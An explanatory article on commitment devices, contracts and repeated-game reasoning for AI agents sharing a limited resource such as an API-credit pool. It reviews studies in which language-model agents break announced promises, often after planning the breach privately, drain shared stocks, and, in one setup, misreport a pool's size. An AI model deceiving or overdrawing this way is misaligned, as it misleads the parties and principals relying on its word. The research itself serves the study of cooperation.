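# Binding agreements among AI agents that share resources: commitment devices, registries and enforcement

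## What makes an agreement binding, and why agents that share a resource may need one

An agreement among AI agents is binding when the agents have good reason to expect one another to keep it, because some arrangement penalises breaches or makes them impossible. An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out actions for a person or an organisation, its *principal*. Agents working for different firms may draw on the same limited resource, such as computing time, a budget or the capacity of an online service. The tools for holding them to an agreed share come mostly from economics and game theory, and the central ones date from the 1950s.

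Access to an online service is a simple case. Programs use such a service through its API (application programming interface), and a customer may have a limited number of API calls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government's industry department, describes a team of agents that share a pool of API credits, which resets each day. Each agent calls the service whenever a call would advance its own task, since none gains by conserving credits. Together they use up the credits long before the reset, and then all the tasks stall, including those of agents that made few calls.

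In that case a single organisation allocates the pool and controls every agent, so it can cap them or rewrite their instructions. Suppose instead that four firms share the account and each sends its own agent. No firm can reconfigure the others' agents, and a firm that tells its own agent to take less mostly leaves more for the others. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can last under these conditions, because over repeated interaction the firms that take what they can soon out-extract the firm whose agents hold back. An AI agent may also take too much even when its principal sincerely intends it to share, because nobody stated that goal explicitly or because the agent weighed it against the task differently than the principal would have.

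The API credit is a *shared resource*, meaning that several agents draw on it and each agent's use leaves less for the others. This creates a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by taking more, but all of them end up worse off if they all do.

### Four agents and a daily pool

In a simple example of the dilemma, four agents, each acting for a different firm, share a daily pool of API calls. Each agent has a daily quota, which it either keeps to or overdraws. An agent's payoff is the value of its day's work to its firm, in arbitrary units. If all four keep to their quotas, each gets 10. An agent that overdraws gains 4 from the extra calls, and the resulting shortage lowers each other agent's payoff by 2.

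A lone overdrawer therefore gets 10 + 4 = 14, and the others get 10 − 2 = 8. If all four overdraw, each gains 4 from its own overdrawing and loses 2 for each of the other three, which leaves 10 + 4 − 6 = 8.

| Agents that overdraw | Payoff to each agent that keeps to its quota | Payoff to each agent that overdraws | Total for the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 38 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
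| 3 | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| 4 | – | 8 | 32 |

If *k* of the other three agents overdraw, an agent gets 10 − 2*k* by keeping to its quota and 14 − 2*k* by overdrawing. Overdrawing is better by 4 whatever the others do, so game theorists would call it a *dominant* strategy. The agent need not be greedy or suspicious to choose it, and a better forecast of the others' behaviour would not change its choice. But each overdraft brings 4 to one agent and takes a total of 6 from the other three, so the group loses 2.

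An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the idea to John Nash's work of 1951. The pool's only equilibrium is for every agent to overdraw. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could raise its payoff from 10 to 14 by overdrawing.

In the example, every overdraft does the same damage. In a real pool, extra calls may do no harm on a quiet day, while a single burst on a busy afternoon may stop all work. The example also covers only one day. Agents that will share the pool again tomorrow have further reasons for restraint, though those reasons may not be enough.

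### From a promise to a binding agreement

Suppose the four agents confer in the morning and each says that it will keep to its quota. Each has made a *promise*, a statement of what it will do, with nothing to penalize or prevent breaking it. The payoffs have not changed. An agent that believes the other three expects to get 10 if it keeps to its quota and 14 if it overdraws. If it believes none of them, it expects 4 and 8 instead, so it overdraws in either case. Reid and colleagues note that agents have in fact bargained in bad faith in simulations.

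A *commitment* is a restriction that an agent accepts on its own later choices. It is *credible* if others have good reason to expect the agent to keep it. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that leaves an agent worse off if it breaks a commitment, or makes breaking it impossible. A *binding agreement* is an agreement among several agents backed by a commitment device.

In the pool, the provider could take the first route by cutting an agent off at its quota, which removes the choice to overdraw. The agents could take the second by accepting a certain loss of 5 for overdrawing. A lone overdrawer would then end with 14 − 5 = 9, less than the 10 it gets by keeping to its quota. Overdrawing is also worse when *k* other agents overdraw, since it leaves the agent with 9 − 2*k* instead of 10 − 2*k*. Any certain loss above 4 makes keeping to the quota the dominant strategy, and if all the agents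 see this, none of them incurs the penalty. However, making the loss certain is much harder than writing it into an agreement.

### Binding oneself and binding one another

People use "commitment" for three easily confused situations, and a device that works in one may be useless in another.

People sometimes want protection from their own later preferences. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, modelled a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each future date by how far off it is. Suppose today has a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4. Tomorrow's weight is only 1.25 times that of the day after, so the consumer plans to treat the two days nearly alike. When tomorrow comes, it has a weight of 1 and the following day 0.5. The ratio is now 2, so the consumer wants to use up more at once than planned. Strotz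 showed that consumers who keep reconsidering will stick to the original plan, whatever their tastes, only if the weights shrink at a constant rate (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on), because otherwise the ratio between two dates' weights changes as they draw nearer.

A consumer who notices the problem can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their future self. They can instead limit their plans to what they expect to carry out. Strotz's examples of precommitment include Christmas savings clubs and his own choice to be paid over twelve months instead of nine. He thought people do not precommit more often because, facing uncertainty, they will give something up to keep their options open. Agents that make binding agreements also lose flexibility, which matters because a quota that suits all four firms in March may suit none of them in June.

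A device of Strotz's kind works even if nobody else knows about it. It doesn't help the four agents in the pool, because their preferences never change. Overdrawing is the better choice for each of them throughout the day.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) examines how people can influence others by binding themselves. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows the buyer's valuation, a simple refusal to pay more is not very convincing. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He therefore has a real reason to refuse, and the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

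The tactic works only under certain conditions, most of which also apply to agents. The seller must be able to see and understand the bet, or the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The third party must also refuse to release the buyer from the bet. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Bets with many people would make a release harder to arrange. Any agreement among agents has a similar weakness if its enforcer will accept payment to release a party. The tactic also fails if buyer and seller commit at the same moment to incompatible prices, because then there is no sale.

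Threats also need to be made binding. Once a threat has failed to deter, the party that made it often has no reason to carry it out, so a threat to punish overdrawing does little to deter it unless the punisher has arranged an incentive to follow through.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school and then seeing it used during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). It is deliberately limited to bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, as when a buyer and seller negotiate the price of a house.

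The agents in the pool can all gain, but only through mutual binding, in which each accepts a restriction because the others do. An agent that bound itself alone and unconditionally would achieve nothing, because the other three would still gain by overdrawing. They would get 10 each and leave it with 4. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, observe that a single *conditional* commitment is enough in the two-player version of this problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best to cooperate.

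With four players, one agent's conditional commitment is not enough. Suppose one agent commits to keep to its quota as long as everyone else does, and to overdraw as soon as anyone overdraws. If a second agent overdraws and the remaining two keep to their quotas, it triggers one further overdraft but still gets 12, more than the 10 it would get by keeping to its quota. If two agents have made the commitment, a third gets 10 whether it overdraws or not. An agent loses by overdrawing only when the other three have all made the commitment, in which case it gets 8 instead of 10. So in this example two firms cannot protect the pool by themselves, however firmly they bind their agents to respond in this way.

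Parties can bind one another through a single agreement that takes effect once they all consent, as with most legal contracts. They can also make separate pledges that depend on one another. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states each pledge to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same.

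### How the idea reached AI agents

Dafoe and colleagues wrote for a research workshop in December 2020, before firms had general-purpose language-model agents to deploy, and took their opening examples from self-driving cars and pandemic preparedness. They wanted AI researchers to study cooperation as a problem in its own right, and they named commitment as one of the capabilities it requires, alongside understanding, communication and institutions. The pool example shows why commitment needs separate treatment, since overdrawing would remain the dominant strategy even if the four agents knew everything about one another and could communicate without limit.

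They distinguish "soft" devices, which change an agent's incentives, from "hard" ones, which take options away. The loss of 5 is soft in this sense, and a cut-off at the quota is hard. They also sort devices into four classes:

- *Reputation.* An agent's good name serves as collateral. An agent with a record of overdrawing might find that others refuse to share the next pool with it.
- *Delegation.* The agents hand the decision to a trusted third party or a central authority, which in the pool could allot the calls itself.
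- *Contracts.* The parties agree on terms within a legal framework, and an authority enforces them.
- *Hardware.* Trusted hardware, cryptographic protocols and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed terms automatically) can support a contract without any central authority.

The classes have no sharp boundaries, and the list was a research agenda. It shows a designer the range of options but gives little help in choosing.

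In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider what people would have to build around agents that can already browse the web and buy things. They define "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which do a different job for road safety than driver training does. Commitment devices are one of the nine kinds of infrastructure they cover. Their examples include escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the parties meet the conditions for releasing it; assurance contracts, in which a pledge takes effect only if enough other people also pledge, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter; and ordinary legal contracts.

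Chan and colleagues describe two uses for these devices. Agents with money to spend could jointly fund projects that would otherwise be underfunded because each party waits for the others to pay. Agents could also agree to refrain from a risky activity as long as the others do, and so avoid the tragedy of the commons, in which users who each act sensibly ruin a resource they share. For example, future agents that develop AI or run AI companies might commit not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards. A quota on API calls would be the same kind of agreement, with far lower stakes.

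Many of the commitment devices people use work through social norms or the threat of action in the physical world, and Chan and colleagues find it unclear how reliably agents built on language models respond to either. In the short term, they expect more from smart contracts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. One agent can publish a program that transfers money under stated conditions, and the other agent can check the program before relying on it. Public distrust after several blockchain scandals may slow adoption, but the main obstacle they see is getting reliable information. If an agreement depends on the physical state of a building, for example, the smart contract is useless without a reliable digital report on the building.

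API calls seem to do well on this test because the provider's meter already counts them. However, someone still has to pass the count to the contract, and all four firms have to trust the meter.

Circumvention may be the more serious limit. Chan and colleagues note that if a commitment consists of a change to an agent's weights, the learned numbers that govern its behaviour, the user can still shut the agent down. In the pool, a firm could retire its restrained agent and start an unrestrained one on the same account. For the commitment to have much effect, the agreement probably has to bind the firm or its access to the account. An agent may also bind its principal to the wrong thing, for example by misreading its user and committing money to a project the user does not support, and closer cooperation among agents may harm people outside the agreement. Chan and colleagues leave large questions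 open, including when the law should enforce commitments between agents and whether private companies will supply enough commitment devices without public help.

They also suggested that such infrastructure might wait, since commitment devices become most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, though they took no firm position on priorities. By August 2026 Reid and colleagues were listing commitment devices, with smart contracts as the example, among the controls that organisations sharing an environment could adopt. They present these devices as a remedy for deceptive bargaining, but for shared resources they turn to blunter measures: mandatory usage limits, prices or quotas built into the infrastructure, and automatic throttling when total use passes a threshold. If the firms consent to such measures in advance, the measures are also commitment devices, and they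 may be all the four agents need for something as easy to meter as API calls.

A designer who wants the four agents to keep to their quotas should first ask whether promises and the prospect of dealing again tomorrow are enough. If not, the designer needs to find terms that all four principals prefer to having no agreement, and then a commitment device to back those terms. The designer then has to decide how to record whom the agreement binds and on whose authority, how to prevent breaches or else detect and penalise them, and who may change the rules later. Before anyone signs, the designer should check whether the agreement would harm third parties.

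## Deciding whether promises and repeated dealings are enough

A binding device costs money to run and reduces flexibility, so the four firms should first find out whether their agents would keep to the quotas without one. Game theorists call a message that is free to send and binds nobody *cheap talk*. In 2026, two research groups tested how language models use it.

### Whether agents keep their word

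In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six single-round games. The prompt gave the rules, told the model to maximise its own payoff, and listed the public announcements made by the model and the other players. The model then chose in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. The researchers tested every combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five, asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

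On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of these situations. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, did so least often (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2%). Group size made almost no difference.

The overall rate combines very different acts. Shi and colleagues sorted the departures by how they affected the model's own payoff and the group's outcome, assuming the other players did as they had announced.

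| Kind of departure | Effect on the model's own payoff | Effect on the group | How often models did it when they had the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gain | No harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gain | Harm | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit | 19.3% |

In one game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. If nearly all the players have said they will stay home, a model that said the same can go without hurting anyone, which is a win-win departure from its announcement. Some of the sabotage may be failed free-riding. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, all players lose heavily unless one accepts a smaller loss, and a model that withdraws its offer to volunteer may be trying to leave that loss to someone else.

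The API pool more closely resembles the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and each does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. Every profitable departure in that game harms the group. In groups of four, five of the nine models ordered the expensive dish every time they had announced the cheap one. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B did so in one case out of four, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

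Shi and colleagues also checked whether the models' reasoning showed awareness that they were departing from their announcements. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to score the reasoning behind 20,428 departures on a scale from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic thinking, for example about being unobserved). For most of the models, most departures scored low. The researchers conclude that the models usually pursue payoff without reflection and that deliberate deceit is less common. If so, a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for an intention to cheat would miss most breaches. But the researchers prompted the models for only brief reasoning, and an announcement may affect a model's choice without appearing in what it writes.

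The bigger limitation is that the models never made these promises themselves. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and they argue that a model that ignores an assigned commitment would probably ignore its own. That is plausible, but GPT-5 may simply have treated the announcement as an irrelevant line in the prompt. A player that ignored its announcement and always ordered the expensive dish would depart from it in half the situations, because half of them start from an announcement of the cheap one. In the Public Goods game, players contribute between 0 and 5 tokens and do best by contributing nothing, so the same player would depart in five cases out of six, or 83%. GPT-5's scores were also 50% and 83%. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would have made such a promise, or whether it would treat one in its own words differently.

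### When agents write their own promises

The companion study *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement, and then chose its action after reading all the announcements. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and these ratings went into its next plan. A breach counts as planned if the agent's announcement differed from its private plan and the agent then followed the plan.

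No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3% of the time in the Weakest Link game, where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in Weakest Link but did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Where models broke their word most often, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaches in private. GPT-5.2 was the exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaches there and seems mostly to have reacted to what the others announced.

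This seems to conflict with the unreflective promise-breaking in the one-round games, but the prompts differed. The planning prompt asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan is generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Agents can break promises without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Each agent earned 2.99 per round, almost the 3.00 it would have earned if everyone had always ordered the cheap dish. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. A designer therefore needs to measure how often agents overuse the shared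 resource as well as how often they break promises.

Repetition made some announcements more accurate. Groups of Claude agents all broke their word in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, and only 6% did in the second. But more accurate announcements did not always lead agents to order the cheap dish. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. The equivalent in the API pool would be four agents that overdraw every day after announcing each morning that they will.

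The four firms may well use models from different providers, and a firm whose agent treats the morning's promises as binding could end up subsidising the other three. Llama tended to act as if other agents' announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude tended to treat them as non-binding. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, against 2.62 for each of the others. Among four GPT-5.2 agents it earned 0.82 against 2.37. The gaps lasted from the first round through the tenth, and they widened when the Llama agent announced last, with the most information about what the others had promised. They were much smaller in the other games.

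### Evidence that talk helps

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played one of four two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds without knowing when play would end. In half of the 19,200 pairings, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. Agents switched actions from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, mutual cooperation was also 26 to 30 percentage points more common, depending on the game, and average payoffs were higher.

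The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they measure different things. Lorè and colleagues counted how often an agent repeated its previous action, not whether it did what it had said, so an agent that overdrew every day would count as consistent whatever it had promised. Also, without messages, two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, changed their action more than 90% of the time, often in step with their partner, so much of the average improvement came from ending this alternation. Some of the improvement may have had little to do with promises. When the researchers replayed past games with unrelated text in place of the partner's message, the text steadied Falcon's predicted choices about as much as the real message had, and Qwen's a little over half as much.

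The rise in mutual cooperation is harder to explain away, and it fits the theory reasonably well. Talk cannot change an agent's best choice in a single day at the API pool. If the agents will meet again, both universal restraint and universal overdrawing may be stable, and talk could help them settle on restraint. They could also settle on overdrawing, as Claude and GPT-5.2 did. The designer first needs to know whether restraint is stable at all.

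### When the prospect of tomorrow is enough

Suppose the four agents keep to their quotas on the understanding that after a single overdraft, everyone will overdraw every day. An agent that keeps to its quota gets 10 each day, while one that overdraws gets 14 today and 8 on every later day. Overdrawing therefore gains an agent 4 today but loses it 2 every day from tomorrow.

Let *δ* be the weight that the agent gives to a payoff tomorrow relative to the same payoff today. The day after tomorrow then has a weight of *δ*², and so on. Keeping to the quota pays if the later losses are at least as large as today's gain:

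2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ + … ≥ 4

The left-hand side adds up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the condition is *δ* ≥ 2/3. The agents have no reason to back down from the threat, because universal overdrawing is already the one-day equilibrium. No agent would therefore gain by departing from the arrangement at any later point either, which makes the equilibrium *subgame-perfect*.

The weight can reflect impatience, doubt that the sharing will continue, or both. If a firm cares as much about tomorrow as about today but the sharing may stop, *δ* is the chance that it continues for another day. If that chance is 2/3, the sharing lasts two more days after today on average, and a loss of 2 on each day exactly cancels the gain of 4.

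More generally, if an agent gains *g* from an overdraft today and loses *l* per day after the arrangement breaks down, the weight must be at least *g*/(*g* + *l*). A firm facing a deadline might gain 10 from extra calls instead of 4. If the daily loss stays at 2, its agent would need a weight of at least 10/12, or about 0.83. Every firm has to meet this threshold even on the day it would gain most from an overdraft, since one overdraft ends the arrangement for all four.

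Ending cooperation for good is also drastic, because the group would lose 8 units every day after a single faulty meter reading. The agents could instead suspend cooperation temporarily, but a shorter suspension deters less. A seven-day suspension would need a weight of about 0.68, and a three-day suspension about 0.81. A one-day suspension never works, because the overdrawer gains 4 from the overdraft and loses at most 2 from the suspension.

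This is a small instance of what game theorists call the *folk theorem*. Friedman (1971) and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved general versions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the point that mutually beneficial behaviour can last if future consequences matter enough. Such behaviour is not guaranteed, because four agents that overdraw every day from the start are also in equilibrium, at any value of *δ*.

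### What breaks the calculation

The threshold assumes that the same four agents meet every day. A firm about to leave the account loses nothing if cooperation collapses after it goes, and a newcomer may not know about the understanding. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, that repetition supports less cooperation when partners vary. The same problem arises if an agent can escape its history by returning under a new name.

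The calculation also assumes that the others notice an overdraft. In the example they always would, because their own payoffs fall from 10 to 8. They don't need to know who was responsible, since everyone responds by overdrawing. In a real pool, a slow afternoon could have many causes, so the others might not recognize an overdraft. If they notice it with probability *p*, the expected later loss is multiplied by *p*, and the required weight rises to 2/(2 + *p*). An even chance of being noticed raises it from 2/3 to 0.8, and a one-in-four chance raises it to about 0.89.

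Repeated dealings are least effective at preventing overuse when the agents know which day will be the last. On that day, no agent has future cooperation to lose, so every agent overdraws. On the day before, each agent knows that restraint will not affect what happens next, so it overdraws then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. A 30-day contract with no prospect of renewal is therefore worse than an open-ended one that either side might end at any time, as long as the chance of another day stays high enough.

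The weight that matters for an AI agent is the one its behaviour gives to the future, which may differ from the weight its firm gives it. A firm may expect to use the pool for years but give its agent a job that has to be finished tonight. If the instructions don't mention anything beyond that job, the agent may act as though the future had no weight at all.

### What agents do with a shared stock

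The API pool refills every morning, whatever happened the day before. In a fishery or an energy reserve, overuse today also reduces tomorrow's supply, so agents have another reason for restraint. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, tested whether groups of language-model agents could preserve such a stock. Most groups failed, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount. Three studies from 2026 clarify when and why groups fail.

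Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of the same model draw electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds, without telling them when the run would end. They told each agent to maintain its own supply and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for the whole group, but did not ask for cooperation. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. The researchers changed only how fast the reserve renewed. When peak renewal covered the group's demand, all three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3) kept the reserve healthy. When demand exceeded peak renewal by 20%, the agents emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, and most of the resulting shortage fell on the same agents in the second half of the run.

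They could have avoided this by cutting their flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. In the researchers' calculations, even purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they gave the next round a weight of 0.94 or more. The models' results resembled those of users with weights of about 0.90 to 0.92. These weights are not comparable with the 2/3 in the API pool, because the simulated users followed fixed rules and never punished anyone, so only their interest in the reserve held them back. The weights also don't measure any real preference inside the models, which might have planned badly or misunderstood the renewal rule. More reasoning helped Gemini considerably but did not help the other two. The study is best read as a warning about relying on repeated dealings when agents can't observe one another, since these agents had no way to make their restraint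 depend on what the others did.

Anonymity is also central to *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which opens with the example of many users' assistants sharing a rate-limited API. The researchers instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either collectively minded or selfish, then had them write strategies for three 20-round games and turn those strategies into code. The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who were earning more.

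| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk (enough players must pay to avert a disaster) | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. Selfish instructions took over in all three games when the groups were large. When groups have only four members, some consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and Willis and colleagues think the high earnings of these groups probably sustained cooperation in two of the games. The copying rule is a simplification, and real users may be slower to change models. But the result suggests that four firms have a much better chance of managing without a commitment device than sixty-four, particularly if they can see only totals.

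Small groups fare worse when one member has more power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left in the pool at the end of a round doubled, up to the original $120. Each run lasted up to 12 rounds. With equal agents, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in every run. Borah then let one agent, the "boss", choose last after seeing what the others had taken. The share of runs in which the pool survived fell by 53% on average. It fell by 77% when the last mover was a "king" with no limit on its own take, and by 87% when the king could also misreport the size of the pool.

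Each model had only five runs per condition, and results varied widely between models. GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run even as king, while GPT-5 did so as boss but never as king. The success of the equal groups also needs a caveat, because the payoffs meant that agents gave up fairly little by holding back. An agent that took $3 earned one point for it but lost three-quarters of a point through its share of what remained, whereas an overdrawer in the API pool keeps its full gain of 4. In two runs that Borah shows, with GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little until the final round and then took a large share, as the argument about a known last day would predict.

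### A test to apply before paying for a device

Before the four firms pay for anything, a designer can work through five steps:

1. *Work out the payoffs.* If taking more pays only when others do so too, an exchange of intentions may be enough. If it pays whatever the others do, as in the API pool, promises alone deserve little weight.
2. *Calculate the threshold for each firm.* Estimate what an overdraft would gain it on its busiest day and what a breakdown would cost it on each later day. Compare *g*/(*g* + *l*) with a cautious estimate of the chance that the firms will still be sharing the next day.
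3. *Check the conditions.* The same firms should expect to go on sharing with no fixed end, see one another's use soon after it happens, and have similar limits. If one of them can act last or take without limit, a good result from step 2 means little.
4. *Run the actual agents together.* Use the models, instructions and workloads that the firms intend to deploy, and include busy days and a newcomer. Record what the agents take as well as what they announce. Shi and colleagues recommend such trials because a model's behaviour in one game or among its own copies is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere.
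5. *Compare the expected loss with the cost of a device.* A complete breakdown lowers the four firms' total from 40 to 32. If the trial suggests a breakdown on one day in four, they lose 2 units a day on average, and a device that costs them more than that in fees and lost flexibility isn't worth having.

Four firms with an open-ended account, steady workloads and a usage report every morning might reasonably start without a commitment device. They probably need one if a firm is due to leave in a month or if the provider reports only the group's total usage.

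## Writing terms that every agent will accept

If promises and the prospect of dealing again aren't enough to prevent overdrawing, the four firms can reduce its payoff with a *payment contract*, which transfers payoff between the parties according to what each does. Agents can still overdraw, but any that do owe the others a payment.

### From proposal to payment

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, set out a procedure with four steps:

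1. *Propose.* One agent proposes a contract, a rule that fixes who will pay whom in each situation.
2. *Accept or veto.* Every other agent accepts or vetoes it. A single veto leaves the original game unchanged.
3. *Act.* The agents choose their actions, knowing whether the contract is in force.
4. *Transfer.* The payments follow automatically from what the agents did.

They define contracts for a *Markov game*, in which the current state *s* and the agents' combined actions *a* determine each agent's reward and the chances of each possible next state. A contract *θ* gives agent *i* a transfer *θ*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), positive if it receives money and negative if it pays. With *n* agents, the transfers have to cancel out in every case:

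*θ*₁(*s*, *a*) + *θ*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *θ*ₙ(*s*, *a*) = 0

Agent *i*'s reward then changes from *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) to *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) + *θ*ᵢ(*s*, *a*). The contract redistributes payoff but neither creates nor destroys it.

Suppose the four firms agree that any agent that overdraws pays 6, with 2 going to each of the other three agents. The transfers from each overdraft then add up to zero.

| Agents that overdraw | Keeps to quota, no contract | Overdraws, no contract | Keeps to quota, with contract | Overdraws, with contract |
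|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | – | 8 | – | 8 |

A lone overdrawer's payoff falls from 14 to 8, and the others' payoffs return to 10. Keeping to the quota is now the dominant strategy. An agent doesn't need to guess what the others will do, because the 2 it receives for each of their overdrafts exactly covers the harm to it.

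Any charge above 4 would deter overdrawing, but a charge of 6 would also exactly compensate the other three agents for the harm. A charge of 5 would leave them slightly worse off after an overdraft, while a charge of 9 would lift each of them to 11, giving them a reason to hope for overdrafts or invent them. Matching the charge to the harm also recovers some of the flexibility that a fixed quota gives up, because it allows overdrafts that are worth more than the harm they do. If a firm with a deadline would gain 10 from extra calls, its agent can overdraw, pay 6 and end with 14 while everyone else still gets 10. The total rises from 40 to 44.

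The contract works on the last day of the account as well as on the first, since it doesn't rely on future cooperation. A faulty meter also does less harm under the contract, because a false reading only moves 6 from one firm to the others, leaving the total unchanged, and doesn't end cooperation.

### Why self-interested agents would reach the best total

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if a sufficiently rich set of contracts is available, their procedure makes every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a fully observed Markov game socially optimal, meaning that it maximizes the agents' total reward. Because this result covers every equilibrium, it is much stronger than the folk theorem, which doesn't rule out constant overdrawing.

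The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. Without a contract, each agent in the pool gets 8. Each of the three responders can veto the contract, so none will accept less than 8. The proposer can therefore get at most the group's total minus 24. If all four agents keep to their quotas, the total is 40, which leaves up to 16 for the proposer.

The proposer can get almost all of that by proposing the charge of 6 and a daily fee of just under 2 from each responder. Each responder ends with slightly more than 8 and accepts. An outcome with a total of only 36 can't be an equilibrium, because the proposer would get at most 12 and could do better by proposing this contract. The same argument rules out every total below 40.

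Each assumption matters in practice:

- *Full observation.* The contract has to depend on what each agent did. If the provider reports only the group's usage, nobody knows whom to charge.
- *A rich set of contracts.* Some available contract must make the best joint behaviour worthwhile for everyone. A flat charge is enough in the simple pool. If extra calls do no harm on quiet days, though, the flat charge would discourage useful work, and the firms would need one that varied with the load.
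- *Transferable reward.* A unit that one agent gives up must be worth a unit to the agent that receives it. Money between firms comes close, but an agent without a budget has nothing to transfer.
- *Perfect enforcement.* Every payment due must actually take place. A charge of 6 that reaches only half of all overdrafts costs 3 on average, which is less than the gain of 4.

The result can also fail if more than one agent makes proposals. Even with one proposer, a good contract may fail if the three responders vote at the same time and each expects the other two to reject it, because then no single vote matters. Having them vote in turn avoids this, because the last to vote knows that its vote decides between 8 and something better.

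### What learning agents did with contracts

Because a theorem about equilibria doesn't show that agents will find them, Christoffersen and colleagues tested the procedure with reinforcement learning, in which programs discover by trial and error which actions bring reward. Two of their test games were already standard in the field. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain, so picking a patch bare stops it from regrowing.

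Under the contract in Cleanup, the other agents paid an agent for the waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent paid the others when it picked apples from a sparse patch. Groups with contracts earned more in total than groups whose agents learned separately without them. The researchers reported the results as graphs without stating welfare values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They also chose the form of each contract and left only the size of the payment to the agents, although working out what to pay for is often the harder part for a designer.

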